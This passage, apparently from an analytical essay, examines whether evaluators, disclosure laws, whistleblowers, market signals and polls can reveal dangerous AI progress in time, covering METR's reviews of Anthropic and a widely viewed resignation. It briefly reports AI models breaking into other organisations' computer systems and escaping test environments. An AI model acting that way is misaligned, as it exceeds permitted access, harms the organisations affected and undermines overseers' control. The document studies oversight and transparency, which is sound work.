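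An earlier review found similar weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff, in which the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR thought it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because its own tests had since shown the model's limits, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field. The lack of such reports was evidence only because the model was on sale, so it would not count as evidence for a model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

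METR also evaluates models just before release, usually with little time. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not determine an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview that Anthropic provided. METR's researchers could use the model for ten business days, and Anthropic could edit their summary before METR approved it.

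Access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access much like an employee's, including company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up its veto over what the team publishes but can still demand redactions in certain categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions are justified. For the assessment of research speed, METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public got METR's conclusion without the main reasons for it.

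In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, METR shares a research centre with employees of those companies, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges is right that METR cannot make Anthropic do anything. But METR has publicly said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that its threshold may have been crossed, which a merely friendly evaluator would have avoided saying.

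Preparing for an outside check can also show a company what it has missed. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, after searching about 141,000 records. In August, while gathering records for METR, it found a batch that this search had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the new batch contained a fourth case. It dated from January, so Anthropic had been unaware of it for about seven months. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

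Most of this evidence concerns one company, and the company that allows outside checks may not be the one that most needs them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also covers Google, Meta and OpenAI. It was a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that the participating companies use internally. Its assessment period ended in mid-March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

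### What the law makes companies disclose

Legal duties matter most for companies that would not volunteer information. California's SB 53 applies now, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rules | What companies disclose | To whom and when | Internal deployment |
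|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | The public, with the model report due by release | The framework must cover risks from internal use |
| SB 53 | Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's emergency services office, normally every three months | Covered, in confidence |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The same office within 15 days, or the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Covered |
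| RAISE Act | Safety framework, periodic risk reports and safety incidents | The public gets the framework; the state gets the risk reports, and incident reports within 72 hours | Covered, mostly in confidence |
| EU code | Safety framework, a report on each model and serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, by market release for model reports and within 2 to 15 days for most incidents; the public may get summaries | A model that a company uses purely internally may fall outside the rules |

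These rules require a company to publish its fullest report on a model only if it releases the model. California would probably have required this report for Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave the model to partners. If only Anthropic's own staff had used the model, the company would have had to send state officials a summary of the risk, but it would not have had to publish a separate report. A company that wants to avoid attention therefore has a small legal incentive not to release its best model.

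California's public records law does not give anyone access to the confidential summaries. From 2027 the emergency services office must publish an annual report on safety incidents, without details that would identify the companies. At the current rate of AI progress, an annual report will come too late to be much use to anyone trying to respond.

SB 53 also leaves much of a safety framework's content to the company. Calvin complained that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the company's approach as necessary for flexibility. To make such documents more informative, Charnock and colleagues list what companies should disclose about an internal model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, both in public system cards and in confidential reports to regulators.

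### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company has left out of its reports, but the law protects only some ways of doing so. California's SB 53 bars companies from punishing staff who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not protect reports to journalists or outside evaluators. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. European whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, can also protect someone who goes public, for instance when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act.

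The limits of the Californian list became important in October 2026, when the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. All three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job.

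Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. SB 53 does not name METR among the parties an employee may safely inform. The three researchers also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If colleagues now say less to evaluators, outside checks will weaken even though the evaluators' formal access is unchanged.

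### Private warnings and public ones

Suppose three companies each tell California in confidence that AI has doubled the speed of their research. State officials know about all three, but each company knows only about itself. A company that would slow down only if the others did will therefore carry on, like the colleagues on Chwe's bus. A public statement would let each company know that its rivals had heard it too.

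*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that competing AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from published papers and reports, because sharing details in private is legally and socially difficult. It also argues that publication lets scientists who have less to gain from fast progress judge whether an evaluator did a good job.

METR's assessment of Anthropic falls between a private warning and a full disclosure. AP (2026) reported the conclusion the day it came out, so AI companies and officials can each assume that the others have heard it. But the others may not believe it, because hardly anyone outside Anthropic and METR has seen the strongest evidence. Mowshowitz repeats a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. That would inform Congress, but it would create common knowledge only if the hearing were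 public.

Anthropic says it keeps some information secret because it could help malicious people, and some because it is commercially sensitive. It described its redactions as removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". There is good reason to withhold training methods and lists of software flaws that engineers have not yet fixed. Cotra also accepts that investigators will have to leave some things out to protect companies' intellectual property. Even a result published without its methods can help competitors, since a company that learns its rival has doubled its research speed also learns that doing so is possible.

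Most of what outsiders need to know would reveal little about how to build the models. The announcement of Mythos Preview described what the model could do without giving attackers the model or the software flaws it had found. Companies could similarly publish test scores for their best internal models, the share of research that AI leads, and serious incidents. Rivals already assume that progress is fast, so this information would probably help governments more than rivals.

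Confidential reports are not enough when the officials who receive them cannot act alone. Under SB 53, for example, California's emergency services office has no power to stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. Stronger measures require action by legislators, and often by other governments, who will not have read the reports.

How often companies publish also matters. If they released the scores of their best internal models every three months, and the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the latest public figures would understate the current time horizon by a factor of up to about 1.8 (2^(3/3.6)). If the doubling time fell to 0.9 months, figures published on the same schedule would understate it by a factor of up to about ten.

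## Whether the economy and markets show it first

A company can keep a model secret more easily than it can hide the data centres it builds or the money it borrows to pay for them. So people outside the laboratories might hope to learn from economic statistics and market prices that AI is becoming very powerful. They will find out in time only if the economy changes, or investors start to expect it to, before the point of no return.

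### Why growth could come too late

Kokotajlo argues that faster growth and the point of no return are separate effects of AI. One set of abilities will speed up the economy and another will bring the point of no return, each after its own delay. Nobody has shown that the two sets of abilities are the same or that the two delays are equal, so growth could accelerate years before or after the point of no return.

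He has several reasons to expect faster growth to come afterwards. AI would have to do many jobs more cheaply than people to raise world growth noticeably, by which he means to about 9% a year or more, but a single very expensive system might be enough to take power. New products take time to spread because they need factories and must compete with established ones, while power can change hands quickly, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI to themselves, in which case its work would not appear in sales figures.

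Christiano still expected growth to come first. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano thought companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies, and so could put each version to use before a much better one existed. He also disputed Kokotajlo's comparison with European conquest, when world output in 1700 still seemed to be following its earlier trend. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was already fast by historical standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries, so someone watching Britain could have seen the change coming. Kokotajlo agreed that the example supported him less than he had thought, and that output in the most advanced countries would be a better guide than world output.

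Output figures can also hide how good AI has become. Suppose a household's usual shopping costs $100, and AI can make $50 worth of it. If AI makes that part ten times cheaper, the shopping costs $55, so the same income buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes it 10,000 times cheaper, the shopping costs about $50, and the same income buys about twice as much. A thousandfold difference between the two AIs makes little difference to how much the household can buy.

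### How steady growth can look sudden

Growth could also arrive late simply because AI starts out as a small part of the economy, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues. Christiano replied with a model in which total output is AI's output plus people's. In the version below, people's output stays at 100 while AI's output triples or quadruples every year.

| Year | AI output if it triples | Growth in total output | AI output if it quadruples | Growth in total output |
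|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | – | 0.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 2.4% | 0.8 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 7.1% | 3.1 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 20% | 12.5 | 9.1% |
| 4 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 33% |
| 5 | 300 | 100% | 200 | 100% |

In both cases, total output first doubles within a year in year 5. If AI's output triples, total output almost doubles over the previous four years, from 101 to 200, and ordinary growth in people's output would complete the doubling, so the takeoff barely counts as slow by Christiano's test. If AI's output quadruples, total output rises by only half over those four years, so the takeoff is fast.

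In the faster case, AI adds only 2.3% to growth in year 2, which could pass for an ordinary good year, but growth is 33% two years later.

Christiano expected the real takeoff to be slower than this model implies, because people and AI produce more together than separately, and because companies can't build computers as quickly as they can copy software. But he also saw a reason it might be faster. Few people work on AI research, so AI could speed up that research once it did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions.

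He had raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as defined by his own test, from 30% to 40–50%. Almost all of the increase came from cases near the boundary, like those in the table. He gave less than a 10% chance to the sudden jump that Yudkowsky's side described.

### What AI revenue can tell us

Christiano thought AI revenue was already evidence against such a jump. On the fast view, he reasoned, general AI systems might earn anything from $10 million a year, the work of ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion before growth explodes. That range covers six tenfold steps. Suppose the fast view gives each step the same probability. In 2023 Christiano guessed that large general-purpose systems would earn about $1 billion that year, which is two steps up:

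Share of the range ruled out = log₁₀($1 billion ÷ $10 million) ÷ 6 = 2/6 = 1/3

Under the slow view, revenue would pass $1 billion, while under the fast view there was a two-thirds chance of this. The fact that revenue passed $1 billion therefore favours slow takeoff by 1 to 2/3, or 3 to 2. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should move to 60% for slow takeoff.

AI revenue has grown a lot since then. Carollo, Crane and other economists at the US Federal Reserve report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. That industry is worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so a reasonable range for AI revenue is $30 billion to $300 billion. The exact figure makes little difference, since revenue of $30 billion would favour slow takeoff by 2.4 to 1, $100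 billion by 3 to 1, and $300 billion by 3.9 to 1. Christiano was also willing to extend the top of his range to $100 trillion, which would reduce the ratio for $100 billion to about 2.3 to 1.

But revenue growing this quickly could also mean a fast takeoff. If revenue rose from $1 billion in 2023 to $100 billion in 2026, it grew about 4.6-fold a year. Even reaching $30 billion would mean tripling every year. In the simple model, growth much faster than tripling leads to a fast takeoff unless it slows down. So the same revenue can be evidence both that weaker AI earns a lot first and that the economy will have little time between its four-year and one-year doublings.

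Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejected the calculation because his belief in fast takeoff did not imply anything about revenue before it. He compared the belief to the law of conservation of energy. Physicists can't work out from that law how quickly the radioactive gas tritium decays, so the decay rate is not evidence against it. Byrnes expected transformative AI to need a design importantly different from today's language models. To estimate what those models could earn, he would look at the markets they might enter. The translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year, and people had used poor machine translation since the 1990s, so he thought $1 billion of AI revenue should have surprised nobody.

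Christiano replied that expecting a fast takeoff does require a prediction, because the takeoff is slow if weaker systems transform the world first. Anyone who expects those systems' revenue to level off must have some idea where. If Byrnes had always been sure that it would level off between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, then its reaching $1 billion gave him no reason to change his mind, but Christiano wanted to know why he would be so sure. Otherwise, each level that revenue passes should make him a little less confident.

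Christiano is right that Byrnes's view rules out some outcomes. But the 3 to 1 figure depends on giving every tenfold step equal odds, which Byrnes is right to reject and which nobody on the fast side had proposed. Byrnes thought language models would probably end up assisting clever people more than replacing them, though he said he could easily be wrong. The mathematical results of 2026 are a more direct test of that expectation than sales are.

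### The interest-rate test

Investors may react to AI years before it affects output. Kokotajlo thought AI companies' share prices would be a better guide than world output, though still not a great one. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed instead watching long-term real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now. Neither do people who expect to be dead. If enough people expect either, fewer of them lend and more want to borrow, so interest rates rise. The basic formula is

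r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth in consumption, and σ measures how much people want to keep their consumption steady over time. ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it. Suppose ρ is 1% and σ is 1. If people expect growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If they become certain that AI will raise growth to 30%, it is 31%.

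The danger of extinction has a similar effect. If there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year, someone who borrows $10 at no interest will repay only $5 on average. The interest rate would have to reach 100% for the average repayment to equal the $10 borrowed.

Chow and colleagues estimated how interest rates would change if investors thought transformative AI had various chances of arriving by various dates. A 50% chance by 2032 would raise the 30-year real rate by 6.5 percentage points. The actual American rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and no real rate in their data had ever exceeded 5%. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within ten years. If investors were wrong, people who bet against long-term US government bonds could make about $1 trillion. Christiano had said publicly that he had made such a bet.

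More than three years later, interest rates still showed no clear sign of a coming boom. The Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, included a discussion of why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet appeared in rates.

A government that saw interest rates jump would learn that investors thought AI was important and fairly near, but not whether they expected it to make them rich or kill them. In the main version of the model, raising the chance that transformative AI destroys humanity from 0% to 100% moves the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

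A lack of movement in real interest rates is also hard to interpret. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used inflation-linked bonds and forecasts from 89 countries and found that real rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth. But they also listed reasons why AI might break this pattern. One is that people save more as a precaution when they become less sure how rich they will be, which lowers rates. With σ at 1, uncertainty about growth with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points would lower the real rate by 2 points (½ × 0.2²).

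Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" covers different kinds of change. The economist Philip Trammell, whose work Chow and colleagues discuss, shows that if growth brings new things to buy, such as a treatment that adds 30 healthy years, people may want money in the future as badly as they want it now. They would then keep saving, and interest rates would not rise.

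Interest rates could also stay low despite expectations of rapid growth if the gains are unequal. In Caleb Maresca's model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes, people own different investments and gain unequally from AI. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. Chow and colleagues had expected inequality to matter less, because rich people's choices have the most influence on asset prices and growth of 30% could hardly happen without benefiting the whole economy. Growth of 11% would still be extraordinary, so Maresca's result seriously weakens the argument that low rates prove investors expect nothing unusual.

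Investors who do expect a sudden takeoff may also have little reason to bet on it, because a bet on rising interest rates never pays if AI kills everyone first. Chow and colleagues answer that such people should still borrow now and spend the money, for instance on AI safety. That is sensible for a philanthropist, but few people can borrow enough at close to the government's rate to affect the market.

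### What bonds do when a new model appears

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) avoided some of these problems by looking at changes in bond yields instead of their level. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and keeps it until it is repaid. The updated version from July 2026 covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released major models.

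Long-term yields fell after the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The simple formula would predict higher yields if each release made investors expect faster growth. To check whether the fall was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Allowing for the number of bonds they tested, they would expect a result this extreme by chance about 4% of the time using 15 trading days on each side of a release, and 13% of the time using 30.

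The pattern is clearer when good news is separated from bad. After 17 of the releases, forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI closer, and after the other 13 they moved it further away. The fall in yields was concentrated around the first group, for which the corresponding chances were 0.7% and 4%. The fall also remained after excluding any single release or allowing for other economic news.

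In a basic model, the simplest explanation for lower yields is that investors expect slower consumption growth or think an extreme outcome, such as extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters, is less likely. If slower growth were the whole explanation, the average release would have cut expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, and all 30 releases together would have cut it by 1.47 points. It is hard to believe that three years of better AI persuaded investors that most future growth had disappeared, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves find the figures surprisingly large.

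Other explanations are more optimistic. AI might make wealthy people richer, and they tend to save much of what they gain, often in safe bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth would make American government debt safer, because growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the price of insurance against an American default, which should have fallen if investors thought the debt was safer.

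Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell when companies released models that only they could run, but rose after releases of models anyone could download. Investors may therefore care about who will profit from AI as well as how good it is.

The study is good evidence that investors take AI seriously enough to trade government bonds differently, but much weaker evidence about what they expect. This limits how far bond prices can create common knowledge. Every trader can see that yields have fallen, and knows that the others can see it too, but can't tell from the yields what the others believe. One may think growth is coming, another that ordinary workers will get poorer, and a third that the government will collect more tax.

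### What the economy showed in late 2026

AI has so far affected the economy mainly through companies' spending on it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. American spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, yet Furman estimates that the boom has raised GDP by only 0.3%. The accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to 0.6%.

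The effect on American output is small because companies import most of the equipment. Spending has risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that goes to imports, which add to output in the countries that make them instead. Those imports still count in Christiano's test, which uses world output. By either measure, the boom is far too small to double output in four years.

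Furman's estimate also leaves out any gain from using AI, so it cannot show whether AI makes workers more productive. He sees signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large". In an analysis they mostly finished in June, Carollo and colleagues similarly conclude that AI has had only a small effect on productivity, and that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI spread. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports a Stanford economist's more optimistic view that companies are starting to benefit from years of costly preparation.

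We would expect weak productivity figures both if AI will never matter much and if companies are still learning to use it. The figures are also a poor guide to how soon AI could become dangerous. At $100 billion a year, AI revenue would be about 0.1% of a world economy worth roughly $100 trillion. Even if that revenue kept tripling every year, it would take more than two years to reach the first row of the table above.

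Labour's share of income, the part that goes to workers in pay and benefits, could change sooner. Suppose a firm with $100 of sales pays $60 in wages, and AI then takes over a third of the work for $5. Wages fall to $40, although the firm sells as much as before. If many firms did this, labour's share would fall sharply before output grew. But the share can also fall because companies raise prices or shareholders do well in a boom, so a fall would not prove that AI was replacing workers. Direct evidence of replacement is limited. Carollo and colleagues find some effect on people early in their careers and in a few occupations, but only small and mixed effects on employment overall.

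Electronics prices have given most consumers a more direct sign of AI's importance. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explains that demand from data centres has raised the cost of parts such as memory chips, and that manufacturers are passing the increase on to buyers. Somebody who pays more for a laptop learns that AI companies are buying a lot of chips, but not what the companies are building with them.

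Investment is the clearest evidence that powerful people expect AI to matter. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet rose from $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. Projected spending for 2026 exceeds $800 billion, more than the cash their operations generate, so the companies increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private lenders. If the buildout continues as he projects, it will average about 3.6% of American GDP a year between 2025 and 2032, a larger share than the railways took.

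Companies' spending is harder to dismiss than their speeches because they would lose so much if they were wrong. Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow enough to justify their spending. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary of the paper, this spending implies that firms expect rapid economic growth but are very unsure about it. The spending could also mean that each firm fears falling behind its rivals. Lenders don't need an opinion about transformative AI if they believe Microsoft will pay its rent.

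Share prices are just as ambiguous. Furman finds that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Investors might be paying so much because they expect AI to make everyone rich. They might also be buying AI shares as insurance, since the shares would be worth more if AI took their jobs or reduced their income. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper written mostly by AI, models this second motive.

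A crash would be hard to interpret too. Investors can lose money on data centres because they borrowed too much or because competition drove prices down, even while AI models keep improving. Furman's simulation suggests that if the building boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. Many people would probably conclude that AI had been overrated.

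## Who has recognised the importance of AI, and what followed

Bond yields and share prices show that investors take AI seriously, but not what they expect from it. Researchers, voters and politicians have been more explicit. Many AI scientists have warned since 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and by September 2026 most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast. Yet few voters treated AI as a leading issue, and a warning that experts had been giving for years could still surprise Congress.

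### What researchers have said

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, hundreds of scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That month the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has since won a Nobel prize, left Google to speak freely about the danger. He put the odds of a catastrophe at 10–20%, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). After that, anyone who followed AI closely could know that some of the people building it thought it might cause human extinction.

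People who sign warnings are probably more worried than their colleagues, so surveys give a fairer picture. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cites AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question specified that people would lose control of AI. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so the second figure should have been no higher than the first. Many respondents were probably making rough guesses, which could easily change with the wording.

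In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam concludes from a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers that they are mostly not concerned. The two surveys may not conflict, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about a current problem such as the spread of false information.

Staff at the leading companies have become more outspoken. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg notes that OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic were among them. A letter like this does more to create common knowledge than an anonymous survey, because the signatories can see who else signed.

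### What voters believe, and how much they care

In late September 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow. Most Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast". Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults also thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

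People answer questions about human survival very differently depending on the wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who thought the chance was only 1% could still say they were concerned. In March, YouGov had asked whether people were concerned that a technology of any kind would end the human race. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a stricter question about whether voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

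| Poll | Date | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| YouGov | March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

These polls covered different people at different times, so wording may not explain the whole difference. But a politician who sees only the first figure could badly overestimate how much voters would give up to slow AI down.

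Much of the rise in concern came before September. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Quinnipiac's figure six months later was 53%. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds a growing political split. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, so a Republican politician could reasonably conclude that his most loyal voters had not changed their minds.

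Voters also tend to have different fears from many safety researchers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. A law against misuse might satisfy the larger group without making a powerful model any easier to control.

Even voters who expect the worst seldom make AI a priority. In The Argument's poll, 27% thought extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. The two groups therefore compare as follows:

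Voters who think extinction is likely: 2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7% name AI as a top issue

All other voters: 4 ÷ 73 ≈ 5% name AI as a top issue

Voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were thus hardly more likely than anyone else to treat it as a leading issue.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger of AI will stay theoretical to people until they see AI affect their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares this to abortion, where polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans once it happened. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives some support to the first part of his argument. In tests of messages on 1,063 people, warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and warnings about extinction had the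 least.

### What people think everyone else believes

All these results show people's own opinions, not what they think others believe, so they can't show whether any of these views is common knowledge. A voter can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and still assume most of the country disagrees.

Pollsters could find out whether Americans know each other's views on AI by adding a second question: "Out of 100 Americans, how many do you think would say AI is developing too fast?" If the average answer were about 64, people's estimates would be fairly accurate. If it were 35, many people would be mistaking the majority's view for a minority's, as in pluralistic ignorance. Nobody seems to have published a survey like this about AI.

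Researchers have asked such questions about climate change. Gallup reports that people in countries including Britain, France and Germany underestimate by 33 to 38 percentage points how many others share their concern. It also cites research showing that such misperceptions can stall public support for a policy that many people privately favour. If Americans misjudge each other's views on AI by as much, many of the 64% may believe they are in a minority.

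Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about others might not change much. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* describes surveys that compared what more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States believed about others with their own willingness to act. Its conclusion may apply less to politicians than to the public, because a legislator needs other legislators' votes to pass a law, whereas somebody can insulate their house whatever the neighbours think. It would therefore be most useful to ask members of Congress how many of their colleagues they expect to support strict rules on AI.

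*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) points to a cheaper method of having a language model estimate the answers. Someone would still have to check its estimates about AI against real people's answers.

### How one resignation became world news

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He gave up his shares in Anthropic when he left, according to Solender (2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

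Some of his former colleagues publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to make superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

By 10 September the post had over 150 million views (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*). When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint about safety, his post had 6.1 million, about one twenty-fifth as many. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, his post had roughly a million in its first two days. One person can account for several views, so these figures don't show how many people read each post.

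More senior people had already made these claims. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that racing to build AI that improves itself was risky. He favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. Meanwhile OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August.

One difference was the response from current staff. A company can dismiss a departing employee as badly informed or disgruntled, but it has a harder time dismissing the head of the team responsible for the problem. The summer's events had also made the danger easier to picture. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, recalls that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer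 systems.

Many people were also already angry at AI companies about data centres and electricity prices. Early in 2026, opinion about data centres had shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, in a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 64% thought it was not good to build data centres rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Someone with a rising electricity bill may have been more willing to believe that AI companies were reckless in other ways too.

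Luck may also have played a part. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. Whether a post starts a cascade can depend on who happens to share it first. Cascades can spread false claims as easily as true ones, so the number of views is not evidence that Coxon was right. The possible role of luck also makes it risky to conclude that any of the other explanations was necessary.

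### Whether the post created common knowledge

The fears of AI's builders had been public since at least 2023, but many people outside the field had not taken them in. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* recounts an interview with Hinton on the BBC programme *Newsnight* the day after Coxon's post. Hinton, who had been giving similar odds for three years, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", and the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god."

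After 8 September it was much harder to be unaware of those fears, or to think that other people were unaware of them. X shows a post's view count, so anyone reading Coxon's could see that millions of others had seen it. The story also spread beyond people who follow technology. Forlini, who reports on AI, heard about it from an arts reporter in a group chat, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take Coxon seriously. A senator could now mention extinction and expect colleagues to know where the idea came from.

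For politicians, this partly served as the fire alarm that Yudkowsky thought would never come, because it made it acceptable to sound afraid. Coxon's post quickly set off the kind of chain reaction that Granovetter's threshold model describes, in which each person acts once enough others have.

It became common knowledge that people who build AI are afraid of it, but not everyone agreed that they were right. One senior Democrat on a congressional committee told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Members of Congress also learned that many of their colleagues were alarmed, but not which laws those colleagues would vote for.

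The polls don't show how much private opinion changed. The share of people in Quinnipiac's polls who expected AI to do more harm than good hardly changed between March and September, but the question was about daily life. A better test would compare answers to the same question about extinction, asked just before and just after 8 September.

### What sceptics made of it

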